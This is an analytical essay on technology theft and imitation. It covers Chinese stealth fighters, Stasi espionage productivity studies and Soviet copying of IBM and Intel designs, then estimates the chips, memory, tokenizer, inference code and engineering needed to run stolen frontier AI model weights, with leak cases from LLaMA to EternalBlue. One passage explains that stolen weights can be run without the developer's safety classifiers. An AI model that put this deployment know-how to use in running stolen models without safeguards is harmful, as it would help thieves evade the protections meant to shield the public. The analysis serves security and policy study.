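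Shephard Media reported that new tailless Chinese fighters and a two-seat J-20 flew in 2025. The tailless aircraft are harder to explain as copies, because the United States had no tailless fighter in service for China to examine. Stolen research may have helped, but Chinese designers still had to make a new aircraft fly. They seem to have learned a good deal from 20 years of building the J-20 and its predecessors.

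A country can also have a comparable aircraft and use it less well. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (June 2026) described a US Air Force analysis by Major Derek Ecklebe, who argued that China sees advanced technology as the basis of American stealth, whereas the Americans succeeded by making stealth one part of a larger air campaign that includes other weapons and tactics. An American officer may not be the most neutral judge of Chinese thinking, but the argument is plausible, since a thief can steal an aircraft's design without learning how its pilots, planners and radar operators work together.

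But China may not need to match each American fighter. According to the full headline of 19FortyFive's June commentary *China's J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters Don't Have To Beat The F-22* (2026), Beijing is building enough of these jets. In a war near its own coast, a larger number of slightly worse aircraft could be good enough.

The Gillis seem right that stolen files were no shortcut to an F-22. They also expected that China would not erode American superiority "any time soon", but that prediction looks weaker than it did in 2019, because China now has two stealth fighters and its own engines for at least some of them. Most of that progress probably came from the long, expensive work that they said a copier could not avoid.

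### What East Germany's spies were worth

Most evidence on espionage consists of individual cases, and people remember the spectacular ones. The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson had much better evidence, a register of what East Germany's spies sent home over two decades. The Stasi, the country's ministry for state security, recorded the date, source and keywords of each scientific or technical item in a database called SIRA, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck.

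SIRA lists 189,725 items received between 1968 and 1989 from 2,968 informants. Half of the informants sent four items or fewer. The most productive, codenamed Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344. About two-thirds of the items that the economists could match to an industry concerned computers and electronics.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, compared these deliveries with total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They asked whether East German industries that received more stolen information then caught up faster with the same industries in West Germany. The working version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), sets out the method in detail. In simplified form, the relationship they estimated is:

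change in the productivity gap over three years = β × (items received ÷ output) + other factors

The gap is measured in logarithms, so a change of −0.05 means it shrank by roughly 5%. The other factors include each industry's patents and how far behind it was at the start. In the 2017 version, β was −0.049 with output measured in millions of euros. A typical increase in deliveries of 1.4 items per million euros of output therefore reduced the gap by 1.4 × 0.049, or about 0.069.

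According to the published study, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without industrial espionage. In the 2017 version, West German productivity was 189% above East German productivity in 1989, which means East Germany was about 35% as productive. If that figure is right, the ratio would have been about 30% without espionage. Two decades of successful spying therefore raised it by about five percentage points, and East Germany remained far behind. The effect estimated in the 2017 version was less than half as large, so the estimate depends a lot on the method.

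The Stasi may have spied hardest on industries where East Germany already expected to do well, which could distort the main estimate. Glitz and Meyersson checked this in two ways. First, they looked only at deliveries they could predict from the informants already active in 1970, before the Stasi could respond to later events. Second, they used the moments when productive informants stopped reporting, often perhaps because they had retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate. They also found no sign that information stolen by East Germany helped other Western countries catch up with West Germany. However, some of those estimates were imprecise, and the analysis covers only 16 industries.

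Espionage helped East Germany most where its productivity was closest to West Germany's. The estimated effect was −0.388 per item per million euros of output for the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap, and −0.032, too small to distinguish from zero, for the quarter with the largest. Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity predicts this pattern, since an industry nearly as advanced as its rival could understand and use what the spies sent.

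A small number of items also seem to have produced much of the benefit. The Stasi graded many deliveries and called only 2.8% of them "very valuable", but these had by far the largest estimated effect. However, items graded as low value appeared to help more than average ones, perhaps because the evaluators were poor judges or because the data are too thin to divide this finely.

The Stasi study also found that industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents of their own. Glitz and Meyersson interpret this as espionage replacing research, which agrees with the historian Kristie Macrakis's work on the Stasi files. The Stasi estimated that its spying had saved about 75 million East German marks in research spending. But patent counts may exaggerate the loss of inventiveness, because an East German company could hardly apply for a patent on a Western invention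 it had stolen.

Macrakis considers the programme ultimately a failure because secrecy conflicted with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success because productivity rose. Both views are defensible, since the spies helped East German factories, but the factories needed more help each year to avoid falling further behind.

East Germany may also be an unusual case. It had a planned economy and faced a Western trade embargo, according to the Barcelona School of Economics summary *The benefits of industrial espionage*. A company that can legally buy a foreign machine has less reason to steal its design.

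Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly disclosed incidents of espionage against American firms, 80% of them for China's benefit. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by about 40%. Failed attempts had no such effect, which suggests that the theft itself caused the decline. American exports in the targeted industries fell by 60% over ten years, but Chinese exports had no net gain.

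The victims' large losses are puzzling if China gained so little. Firms may be more likely to discover or report the worst thefts, and export figures miss goods that Chinese firms sell at home. The result also fits the idea that a stolen design is less useful to the thief than to its owner. The losses were largest in industries that spent relatively little on research, where a stolen technology is more likely to remain useful for years. In a fast-moving industry, the victim may soon replace it.

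### Copying a moving target

East Germany's computer industry is a case where the victim replaced the copied design. By 1970 East German specialists had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM System/360, the most important mainframe family of the 1960s. IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964, and it announced the successor, the System/370, in 1970. By 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

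The Soviet Union had made the same choice. In the late 1960s, it agreed with its allies to build a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360, and the first Soviet models appeared in the early 1970s. Copying IBM made sense because compatible machines could run the large amount of software already written for the original. But it also meant that Soviet computers had to follow IBM's design decisions. Soviet engineers who had been developing their own designs had to spend their time working out what IBM had done several years earlier.

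Chips made copying even harder. To copy one, engineers photograph its circuits, remove a layer, photograph the next and redraw the pattern. The photographs show where the transistors are, but not the temperatures, chemicals and cleaning methods used to make them. The engineers also need their own production line that can print details as small as the original's. Intel introduced its 8080 processor in 1974, and the Soviet copy appeared around the end of the decade, by which time Intel was selling the more powerful 8086.

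If the best available product doubles in performance every d years and a copier needs c years to reproduce it, the best product will be 2^(c/d) times as good as the copy by the time the copy is ready. Memory chips of that period roughly quadrupled in capacity every three years, so d was about 1.5. A copier that took six years ended up with a chip that had one-sixteenth the capacity of the best one. If more spies had cut the delay to three years, the copy would still have had only a quarter of the capacity. A copier can reduce its lag by working faster, but it cannot get ahead this way.

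East Germany's attempt to make a one-megabit memory chip followed this pattern. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for documents and samples. Manufacturing information arrived in May 1988, a memory chip in June and further technology in September. Foreign companies were already making the product that East Germany was still trying to develop. Macrakis, quoted by OODA Loop, says that East Germany's industrial espionage stalled once the country concentrated on advanced computing.

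The productivity figures are consistent with this. In computers and electronics, the sector the Stasi targeted most, West Germany's lead grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. The 2017 estimates suggest it would have reached 562% without espionage. Spying therefore made a large difference, but East Germany still fell further behind, and Meyersson said of espionage that "it's not a strategy to become a world leader."

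How much the age of a stolen design matters depends on why the thief wants it. The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 copied a four-year-old design, but it could still destroy a city. The Tu-4 bomber was already ageing when it entered service because fighters had improved, and a stealth aircraft loses some of its value whenever radar improves. A stolen AI model is like both the bomb and the aircraft, because it keeps its abilities but falls behind as its competitors improve.

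A country that starts by copying can still catch up. Before the First World War, Japan bought foreign warships, studied and tested them, and then improved on them. By 1912 or 1913 it had commissioned battleships faster and larger than their British counterparts. Japan's engineers used foreign technology to learn how to design the next version themselves, whereas East Germany's chip makers kept asking their spies for it. The designers of China's J-20 may have followed a path similar to Japan's.

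## What it takes to run stolen model weights

Soviet engineers made 40,000 drawings to copy the B-29, and Khariton's team spent years learning to manufacture a bomb that Fuchs had already described. A thief with a model's weights can skip this kind of work because the file is the finished product, not a plan for making one. The weights are the core component for running a model, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), and the largest files take up terabytes and fit on a few ordinary disks.

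The copy is also exact, whereas Tupolev's engineers had to guess Boeing's tolerances. A computer copies trillions of numbers without changing any of them, so the copied model has all the original's abilities and faults. MacKenzie and Spinardi contrasted re-creating a skill with copying a computer program, which takes far less effort than writing one.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), describes stolen weights as an "immediate, deployable capability". Whoever has the file can run the model, adapt it with further training and profit from it without doing any more research. This is mostly right, but it assumes that the thief has suitable chips and several smaller pieces of software.

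### The parts of a working model

Open-weight models are a good guide to what a thief would need besides the weights, because everyone who downloads one has to get it running. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and of its successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. Moonshot's site, Kimi, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with more training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. K3 is the same size, so what it takes to run K3 is a reasonable guide to what it takes to run K3.1 Pro.

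Before K3's release, the hosting company Northflank listed what outsiders still needed: the weights, the licence, the configuration and tokenizer files, compatible inference software and Moonshot's advice on setting it all up. A thief can ignore the licence. But the developer of a closed model publishes few of the other items, so someone who had only its weights would have gaps to fill:

| Part | Open-weight model | Closed model, with only the weights |
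|---|---|---|
| Description of the architecture | Public | Partly readable from the file, and the rest guessable |
| Tokenizer | Public | Missing, unless the developer has published it |
| Prompt format | Public | Missing, but partly guessable by experiment |
| Inference code | Public | Public for common designs, missing for new ones |
| Chips | To buy or rent | To buy or rent |
| Engineers | One or two for a single machine | More, to fill the gaps |

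The architecture is the order in which the model does its calculations. A weights file normally consists of labelled tables of numbers, and an engineer can work out much of the architecture from their names and sizes. Some settings can't be worked out this way. K3, for example, contains 896 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them at a time. Someone with only the weights could count the experts but would have to guess how many the model uses at once. They could test each guess in minutes by running the model, since a wrong setting makes its answers worse, whereas Khariton's team could not test a bomb that way.

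The tokenizer cuts text into fragments called tokens and gives each a number, since the model works only with numbers. The weights show how many tokens there are but not which fragment each number stands for. Without the tokenizer, a thief would have a working model but no way to translate its input and output between text and numbers. Working out which number stands for which fragment should be possible, because common words and punctuation turn up in predictable places, but it would be tedious.

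K3 also needs conversations in a particular format, with special markers that separate the user's words from the developer's instructions and from the results of tools such as a web search. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Moonshot supplied a small program to place these markers, whereas most developers supply a simple text template. The software running the model must then sort its output into reasoning, answers and requests to use a tool.

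Inference code carries out a model's calculations, and vLLM is a free and widely used example. It supported K3 on the day of the release, but its developers had started earlier and had to write a lot of new code. Most of K3's layers use an unusual method for keeping track of long texts, so the developers had to redesign how vLLM stores and reuses earlier calculations. Moonshot helped by publishing some of its own code, and an independent programmer then made that code faster.

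K3 was easy to run by the time it came out. Runpod, a company that rents out AI chips, published a guide to getting the model working from an empty account in about an hour, most of it spent waiting for the file to download and load.

Someone who stole a closed model with a new design would have to do the vLLM team's work without the developer's help. A company that already runs its own large models could probably do this in weeks, though that is a guess. A criminal group with no such experience might take much longer or fail. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the difficulty δ is close to zero for a complete set of files and somewhat higher for the weights alone.

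### Moving a model to different chips

Weights are not tied to one maker's chips, since any AI chip can multiply numbers, but the inference code often is. To run fast, the code relies on kernels, short programs that engineers tune for a particular chip. For one of K3's new calculations, the vLLM team wrote a portable kernel and a faster one that works only on some of Nvidia's recent chips. A model moved to an unfamiliar chip may therefore run slowly until someone writes better kernels for it.

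Model weights can be hard to run even on a different generation of the same company's chips. K3 stores most of its weights in a four-bit format that Nvidia's older H200 chips have no circuits for, so software has to convert the numbers first. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on trying to run K3 on these chips, found that one free inference engine worked but that vLLM hit a memory fault while loading the weights.

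Running an American model on chips from Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, would be a bigger change. The experience of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek suggests that this used to be hard and is getting easier. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis said in an earlier report, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, that DeepSeek still produced most of its tokens on Western hardware.

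DeepSeek and Huawei have since put a lot of work into the problem. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that neither could have solved it alone, because Huawei had no leading AI model to test its chips with and DeepSeek could not buy the chips it needed. At the end of September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of its main software libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. In December it published the inference code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950 for customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours of real traffic, the model typically began its answers in 0.28 seconds and wrote about 138 tokens a second for each user.

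Huawei can also adapt to other companies' models quickly. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) reports that Huawei and six inference platforms outside China announced support for K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights. But Huawei had Moonshot's published designs to work from. A stolen closed model written for Google's chips, for instance, might come with inference code that is useless on Huawei's Ascend chips, or with no inference code at all.

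AI models can now do some of this work themselves. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's tests, K3 spent 24 hours improving four kernels without human help and cut the running time of one from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds. The tests used Nvidia's H200 and a chip from another maker. A thief could run a stolen model slowly at first, then use it to improve its own kernels.

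### Prompts, tools and agent software

A model that only answers questions needs little else. An agent, which carries out a long task by itself, also needs software that lets it run programs, search files, keep notes and recover from mistakes. This software is often called a scaffold or harness. The weights do not include it, or the instructions that the developer adds to every conversation.

Small differences in a harness can matter a lot because errors build up. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. When p is 95%, it finishes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. If better tools and error checks raise p to 99% with the same weights, it finishes about 61% of the time.

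Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include harnesses in the know-how that a developer might want to protect separately from the weights, and note that such techniques are fairly cheap and simple to apply. A thief could start with a public harness and adjust it by watching where the agent fails. The developer may have trained the model to use in-house tools, so it could perform worse with a substitute harness for a while. This is a real handicap, but much smaller than the one Soviet factories faced when they had to make a B-29's tyres.

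### The memory for one copy

To answer quickly, a model needs its weights in the fast memory attached to the chips. The total memory required is roughly

M = P × b + C

where P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes that store each one, and C is the space for conversations in progress. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, a common precision, the weights would fill 5.6 terabytes, and at half a byte they would fill 1.4, as 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, calculates.

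The K3 file is 1,561 gigabytes, more than the 1,400 it would take at 4 bits per parameter, because Moonshot stored some parts more precisely. The average is about 4.5 bits, or 0.56 bytes, per parameter. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, so K3 doesn't quite fit. Eight of the newer B300s have 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves 743 for conversations. K3 uses only about 104 billion parameters, or 4% of the total, for each token, but the experts it uses keep changing, so all of them have to be in memory.

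Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for a machine with eight B300s, or about $630,000 a year. A thief who wanted to own the hardware would pay more at the start. 字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), an article on the cost of running open-weight models, gives these prices in China:

| Model | Parameters | Chips | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 8 H200 | 1.9 million yuan ($260,000) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 16 H200 | 3.8 million yuan ($530,000) |
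| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 64 B200 | 25.6 million yuan ($3.6 million) |

The K3 figure covers only the chips, and it follows Moonshot's advice to use at least 64 of them. According to vLLM, 16 B200s are enough to run the model, and at the same price per chip they would cost 6.4 million yuan ($900,000). In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, 快刀青衣 (2026) puts 64 chips at only about 17 million yuan, apparently because the estimate is for an older type. Those 64 chips would draw about 45 kilowatts, which is far more than a house can supply but little for a business.

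Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes, and a stolen one might be larger. A model with 10 trillion parameters at one byte each would need 35 B300s for the weights alone. Five of Runpod's machines would hold the weights and leave some room for conversations. Renting them would cost about $360 an hour, which a small company could still afford.

People can run K3 on much less hardware if they are willing to wait. *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build* (Downing, 2026) describes a hobbyist who kept most of the model in slower memory and ran it with two old gaming cards. The setup produced 3.11 tokens a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take more than five minutes. vLLM produced 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 of Nvidia's best chips, so the same answer would take about eight seconds.

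vLLM ran K3 faster still when a small draft model predicted several tokens ahead and K3 checked them all at once. This raised the speed to 370 tokens a second on the same chips. Inferact, which worked with the vLLM team, had trained the draft model for K3 and published it. A thief would have to train a draft model for the stolen model or accept the lower speed.

### Millions of users and thousands of agents

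A small group needs only one machine. Runpod's set-up can handle 16 conversations at once, each up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. Sixteen agents running around the clock may be enough for a criminal gang or a spy agency's first trial.

Using the model across an economy means running many conversations at once, and Runpod's machine handles two per chip. Larger groups of chips can handle more per chip because they share one copy of the weights. In a group of 64 B300s, the weights take up 1,561 of 18,432 gigabytes, which leaves 16,871 for conversations. That is almost 23 times as much room as in a group of eight, with only eight times as many chips. If memory is the only limit, the larger group can handle about 360 conversations, or between five and six per chip.

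The number of conversations in progress depends on how long people use the model. If N people each keep it busy for t minutes a day, an average of N × t/1,440 conversations are running at any moment. Ten million people who use it for ten minutes each come to about 69,000. These estimates show how the chips add up:

| Use | Conversations at once | B300 chips, in groups of 8 | B300 chips, in groups of 64 |
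|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents, working non-stop | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,800 |
| 10 million users, 10 minutes a day each | 69,000 | 35,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 million agents, working non-stop | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 176,000 |

At Runpod's price of about $9 per chip per hour, the 10,000 agents would cost between $16,000 and $45,000 an hour. A million would cost $1.6 million to $4.5 million an hour, assuming that many chips were available to rent. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Shorter conversations take up less memory, so each chip could handle more of them, until processing speed became the limit. But users tend to arrive at the same times of day, which would require more chips.

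The skill needed grows much more slowly than the number of chips. Once engineers have one group of 64 chips working, they can load the same software onto the next thousand groups. They will need more staff to replace broken parts and spread the traffic evenly, but not a thousand times as many.

Skill can, however, reduce the number of chips. When an agent takes its next step, it usually sends the model the whole conversation again with a little added. Good inference software keeps the earlier calculations in a cache and processes only the new part. DeepSeek's figures show how much this helps. Each Ascend chip can read 26,030 new tokens a second, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). If a share h of the input is already in the cache, the chip's effective speed is

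26,030 ÷ (1 − h)

tokens a second. DeepSeek's h was 97.2%, which gives about 930,000.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, counted 164 trillion tokens in one week of October 2026, according to *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新* (刘, 2026). That is about 271 million a second. If all of them were input, DeepSeek's system could process them with about 290 chips. It would need about 1,040 if 90% of the tokens were in the cache, and about 10,400 with no cache. Generating the answers would take more chips, and the numbers would differ for other models, but poor software could clearly waste most of a large data centre.

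Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* makes a similar point about K3. Moonshot reports that more than 90% of the input for coding work comes from its cache, but a customer who runs K3 independently starts with different traffic and a different system, as would a thief. However, DeepSeek has published its code, so part of this skill is now available as a free download.

Even the developers who know a model best can run short of chips to run it. Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on 19 July 2026 because it was short of compute, according to a headline from Yicai, the outlet that published 吕's report.

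### How much compute China has

American officials worry most about China, whose supply of chips is limited. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They estimated how much power the buildings could use by counting the cooling units in satellite images, and used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

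They estimated that Horinger was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these have as much compute as about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, an older chip that researchers use as a standard unit. The true H100 equivalent could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the American data centre that Cottier and Bye rank as the world's largest, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger.

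A B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, so Horinger is equivalent to about 32,000 B300s. This conversion is crude because it compares the chips' speed but not their memory. By the estimates above, Horinger could run 65,000 to 184,000 simultaneous conversations with a model like K3, and Colossus 2 could run 0.9 million to 2.6 million. Even with the less efficient set-up, Horinger, a single Chinese site, could serve roughly 10 million people for ten minutes each a day.

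China as a whole has much more computing power. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. A million agents would need between 440,000 and 1.25 million H100s, so China could run a stolen model on a very large scale only by taking most of these chips from other work. More chips are on the way, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT chips at one site.

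Memory may be a tighter limit than the number of chips. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that holds the weights and the conversations, so a shortage limits how many agents China can run. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows.

Imports could quickly increase China's supply of AI compute. If the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more AI compute than China could make for itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Export rules may therefore affect what China could do with a stolen model more than any shortage of engineers would.

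Chinese companies would also have to decide whether a stolen model was worth the chips needed to run it. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. A company that replaced K3.1 Pro with a stolen copy of Opus 5.5 would gain little for that kind of work. A much better stolen model would be worth the switch, but the chips running it couldn't be used to run Chinese models or train new ones.

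## Leaked models and stolen hacking tools put to use

People have usually got leaked AI models running within days. Those models were much smaller than today's best, so this section also covers large models that their developers published and EternalBlue, a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

| File | Became public | Early use | Time taken | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
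| NovelAI's image model | October 2022 | Making pictures at home | Days | Hobbyists with gaming computers |
| Meta's LLaMA language model | 3 March 2023 | Answering test questions | 1 day | One person with about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory |
| Mistral's language model Miqu | January 2024 | Comparisons with other models | Days | Hobbyists |
| GLM-5.2, an open-weight model | 16 June 2026 | Analysing security logs | A month at most | A technology company with its own servers |
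| EternalBlue | 14 April 2017 | WannaCry attack, 12 May | 28 days | North Korean hackers |
| EternalBlue | 14 April 2017 | NotPetya attack, 27 June | 74 days | Russian military intelligence |

### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

NovelAI sells AI tools for writing and drawing. In October 2022, days after it launched an image generator, a hacker broke into its code repositories, and the weights and source code soon spread over file-sharing networks. The company had made the generator by further training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on anime pictures, so people who ran Stable Diffusion at home already had the hardware and most of the software they needed. Within days, the most popular free program for running Stable Diffusion could run NovelAI's model too. Hobbyists then blended the stolen weights with those of other models, often just by averaging the numbers, and gave the results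 away. NovelAI stayed in business and released a much better image model a year later.

Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked shortly before its planned release in August 2022. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, users of the anonymous message board 4chan used the model to make pornographic fakes of celebrities. This took very little skill.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to CyberScoop, Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a link to download them on 4chan. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reports that a user named David Rose had the smallest model running by the next day, but was "really not sure" about its first answer.

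His doubts were reasonable, because Meta had trained LLaMA to continue text, not to follow instructions, which made it awkward to use as a chatbot. Outsiders soon improved it. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that he said he had written in an evening. The program ran on an ordinary laptop and stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the smallest model from about 14 gigabytes to 4.

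Three days later, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the same model that followed instructions. They had trained it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, at a total cost of less than $600. The team withheld Alpaca's weights while it discussed their release with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, which noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. But the team had published its examples and training code, and other people made their own versions within days.

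In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded an AI model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing such models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. TechBriefly (2024) dates his statement to 31 January. VentureBeat reported that the leaked copy was quantised, meaning its weights were stored less precisely to save memory. The Decoder reported that in early tests by hobbyists, Miqu mostly matched or beat Mistral's best published model, and on one benchmark it came second only to OpenAI's GPT-4.

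Miqu was ten times the size of the LLaMA model that Rose had tried, but it was probably easier to run. It leaked in the format used by llama.cpp, so anyone who had that program could load it immediately. Mistral had also built it from Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA that Meta had published the previous summer. In less than a year, hobbyists had built much of the skill of running a language model into free software, as manufacturers had built the PCR technician's skill into a machine.

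The LLaMA and Miqu leaks apparently didn't require any hacking either. The developers had given the files to outsiders, and at least one of those outsiders passed them on.

### Models that anyone can download

Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as the model that Rose ran, so the early leaks are weak evidence of how quickly outsiders could use a leading model today. Recent open-weight releases are better evidence. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which is about a quarter of K3's size, on 16 June 2026, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. Exactly a month later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had used GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure to analyse the logs of a security incident. Hugging Face therefore took at most a month to get the model running, and may have taken much less. An ordinary business might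 have taken longer, because Hugging Face specialises in AI models and had suitable machines.

Outsiders could run K3 even sooner, on the day of its release. But Moonshot helped the vLLM team, and a thief would not get that help.

Groups linked to governments use published models too. In February 2025, OpenAI reported on a surveillance tool, linked to the Chinese state, that monitored social media for criticism of China. According to the AI Incident Database's *LLaMA* page, the tool was believed to run on a version of Meta's model. OpenAI found it because one of the developers had allegedly used OpenAI's technology to debug the code. Apparently, the developers easily obtained a free model but still wanted a better one for programming.

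A thief has less to gain from stealing a model when capable ones are available for free. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported a common view that open models were three to six months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a stolen model gives the thief abilities that would have been free to download within about six months anyway. That may not justify the trouble for a criminal gang, but an intelligence agency might think six months of better hacking tools well worth having.

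A stolen model may also come with fewer safeguards than the one the public uses. Perrigo notes that users can sometimes strip the guardrails out of an open model. Some of a closed model's safeguards are separate from its weights. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5, which was generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which only invited organisations could use, had identical weights, but Fable had more classifiers. A thief who copied Fable's weights would therefore also have copied Mythos, and could run it without the classifiers.

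### EternalBlue

EternalBlue used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers. The NSA had reportedly relied on it for about five years. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering stolen NSA tools for sale, and on 14 April 2017 it published EternalBlue for free, along with the NSA's software for operating it.

The theft of EternalBlue is probably the closest earlier case to a theft of model weights. EternalBlue was a file, so anyone could make a perfect copy, and its new users didn't have to know how the NSA had found the flaw it exploited. Unlike LLaMA or Miqu, it was an internal tool that the NSA had never meant to share. Outsiders still had it working within weeks, and by 2 May at the latest, criminals were using it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

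WannaCry is especially useful evidence because its makers first used it without EternalBlue. It was ransomware, a program that scrambles a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to restore them. The security company Symantec found that earlier versions, which the attackers had to spread with stolen passwords, infected a handful of organisations between February and April 2017. The version released on 12 May was much the same program with EternalBlue added, which let it spread between computers without help. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

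EternalBlue did not make the attackers any better at the rest of their work. WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and stopped if it got a reply. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed the address and registered it for about $11, which largely halted the attack on its first day. The payment system was also badly designed, because the attackers had no easy way to tell which victims had paid. Victims who paid rarely got their files back, and this soon became known. The attackers had collected only about $140,000 by August, although the damage ran into billions of dollars.

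Russian military intelligence added much more of its own to NotPetya. Its hackers broke into the company behind a popular Ukrainian accounting program and hid NotPetya in a software update. NotPetya also stole passwords from the computers it infected. EternalBlue no longer worked on computers that had installed a fix Microsoft released in March, a month before the leak, but NotPetya could use the stolen passwords to reach many of those computers.

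NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It wrecked computers across Ukraine, then spread to multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and to Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. It is unclear whether the attackers misjudged how far it would spread or didn't care, but they probably didn't intend to hit Rosneft.

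The 28 and 74 days are better read as upper limits on the time it took to get the stolen tool working. The Russians had to prepare a larger operation, and they may have been ready earlier, since they launched it on the eve of a Ukrainian national holiday. So the 46 days between the North Korean attack and theirs don't show that the Russians found EternalBlue harder to use.

At least one group seems to have obtained NSA methods without stealing any files. Symantec reported in 2019 that Chinese hackers had been using their own variant of some of the NSA's tools since March 2016, a year before the leak. They may have developed the variant by studying an American attack on a computer they were watching. That would be reverse engineering, like the copying of the Sidewinder, and would have taken considerable expertise. After the leak in April 2017, people with far less expertise could download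 the originals.

EternalBlue is an imperfect comparison for a stolen model. It was small enough to run on any computer, whereas a leading model needs expensive chips. But EternalBlue lost value each time someone installed Microsoft's fix. Nobody can weaken a stolen model this way because it runs on the thief's own machines, although the targets of its attacks can improve their defences. The Shadow Brokers also published EternalBlue, so thousands of people could study it and share what they learned. A government that stole a model would presumably keep it secret and have to rely on its own engineers.

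### What a stolen internal model would lack

People who obtained the leaked models had nearly everything they needed to run them. NovelAI's hacker took the source code as well as the weights, Meta had already published the code for running LLaMA, and Miqu worked with a free program. Developers of open-weight models also publish instructions and often answer questions. Someone who copied only the weights of an unreleased model would have to work out the rest alone.

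No public case shows how long that would take. EternalBlue suggests that outsiders can use a stolen hacking tool without its maker's support, but it came with the software needed to operate it.

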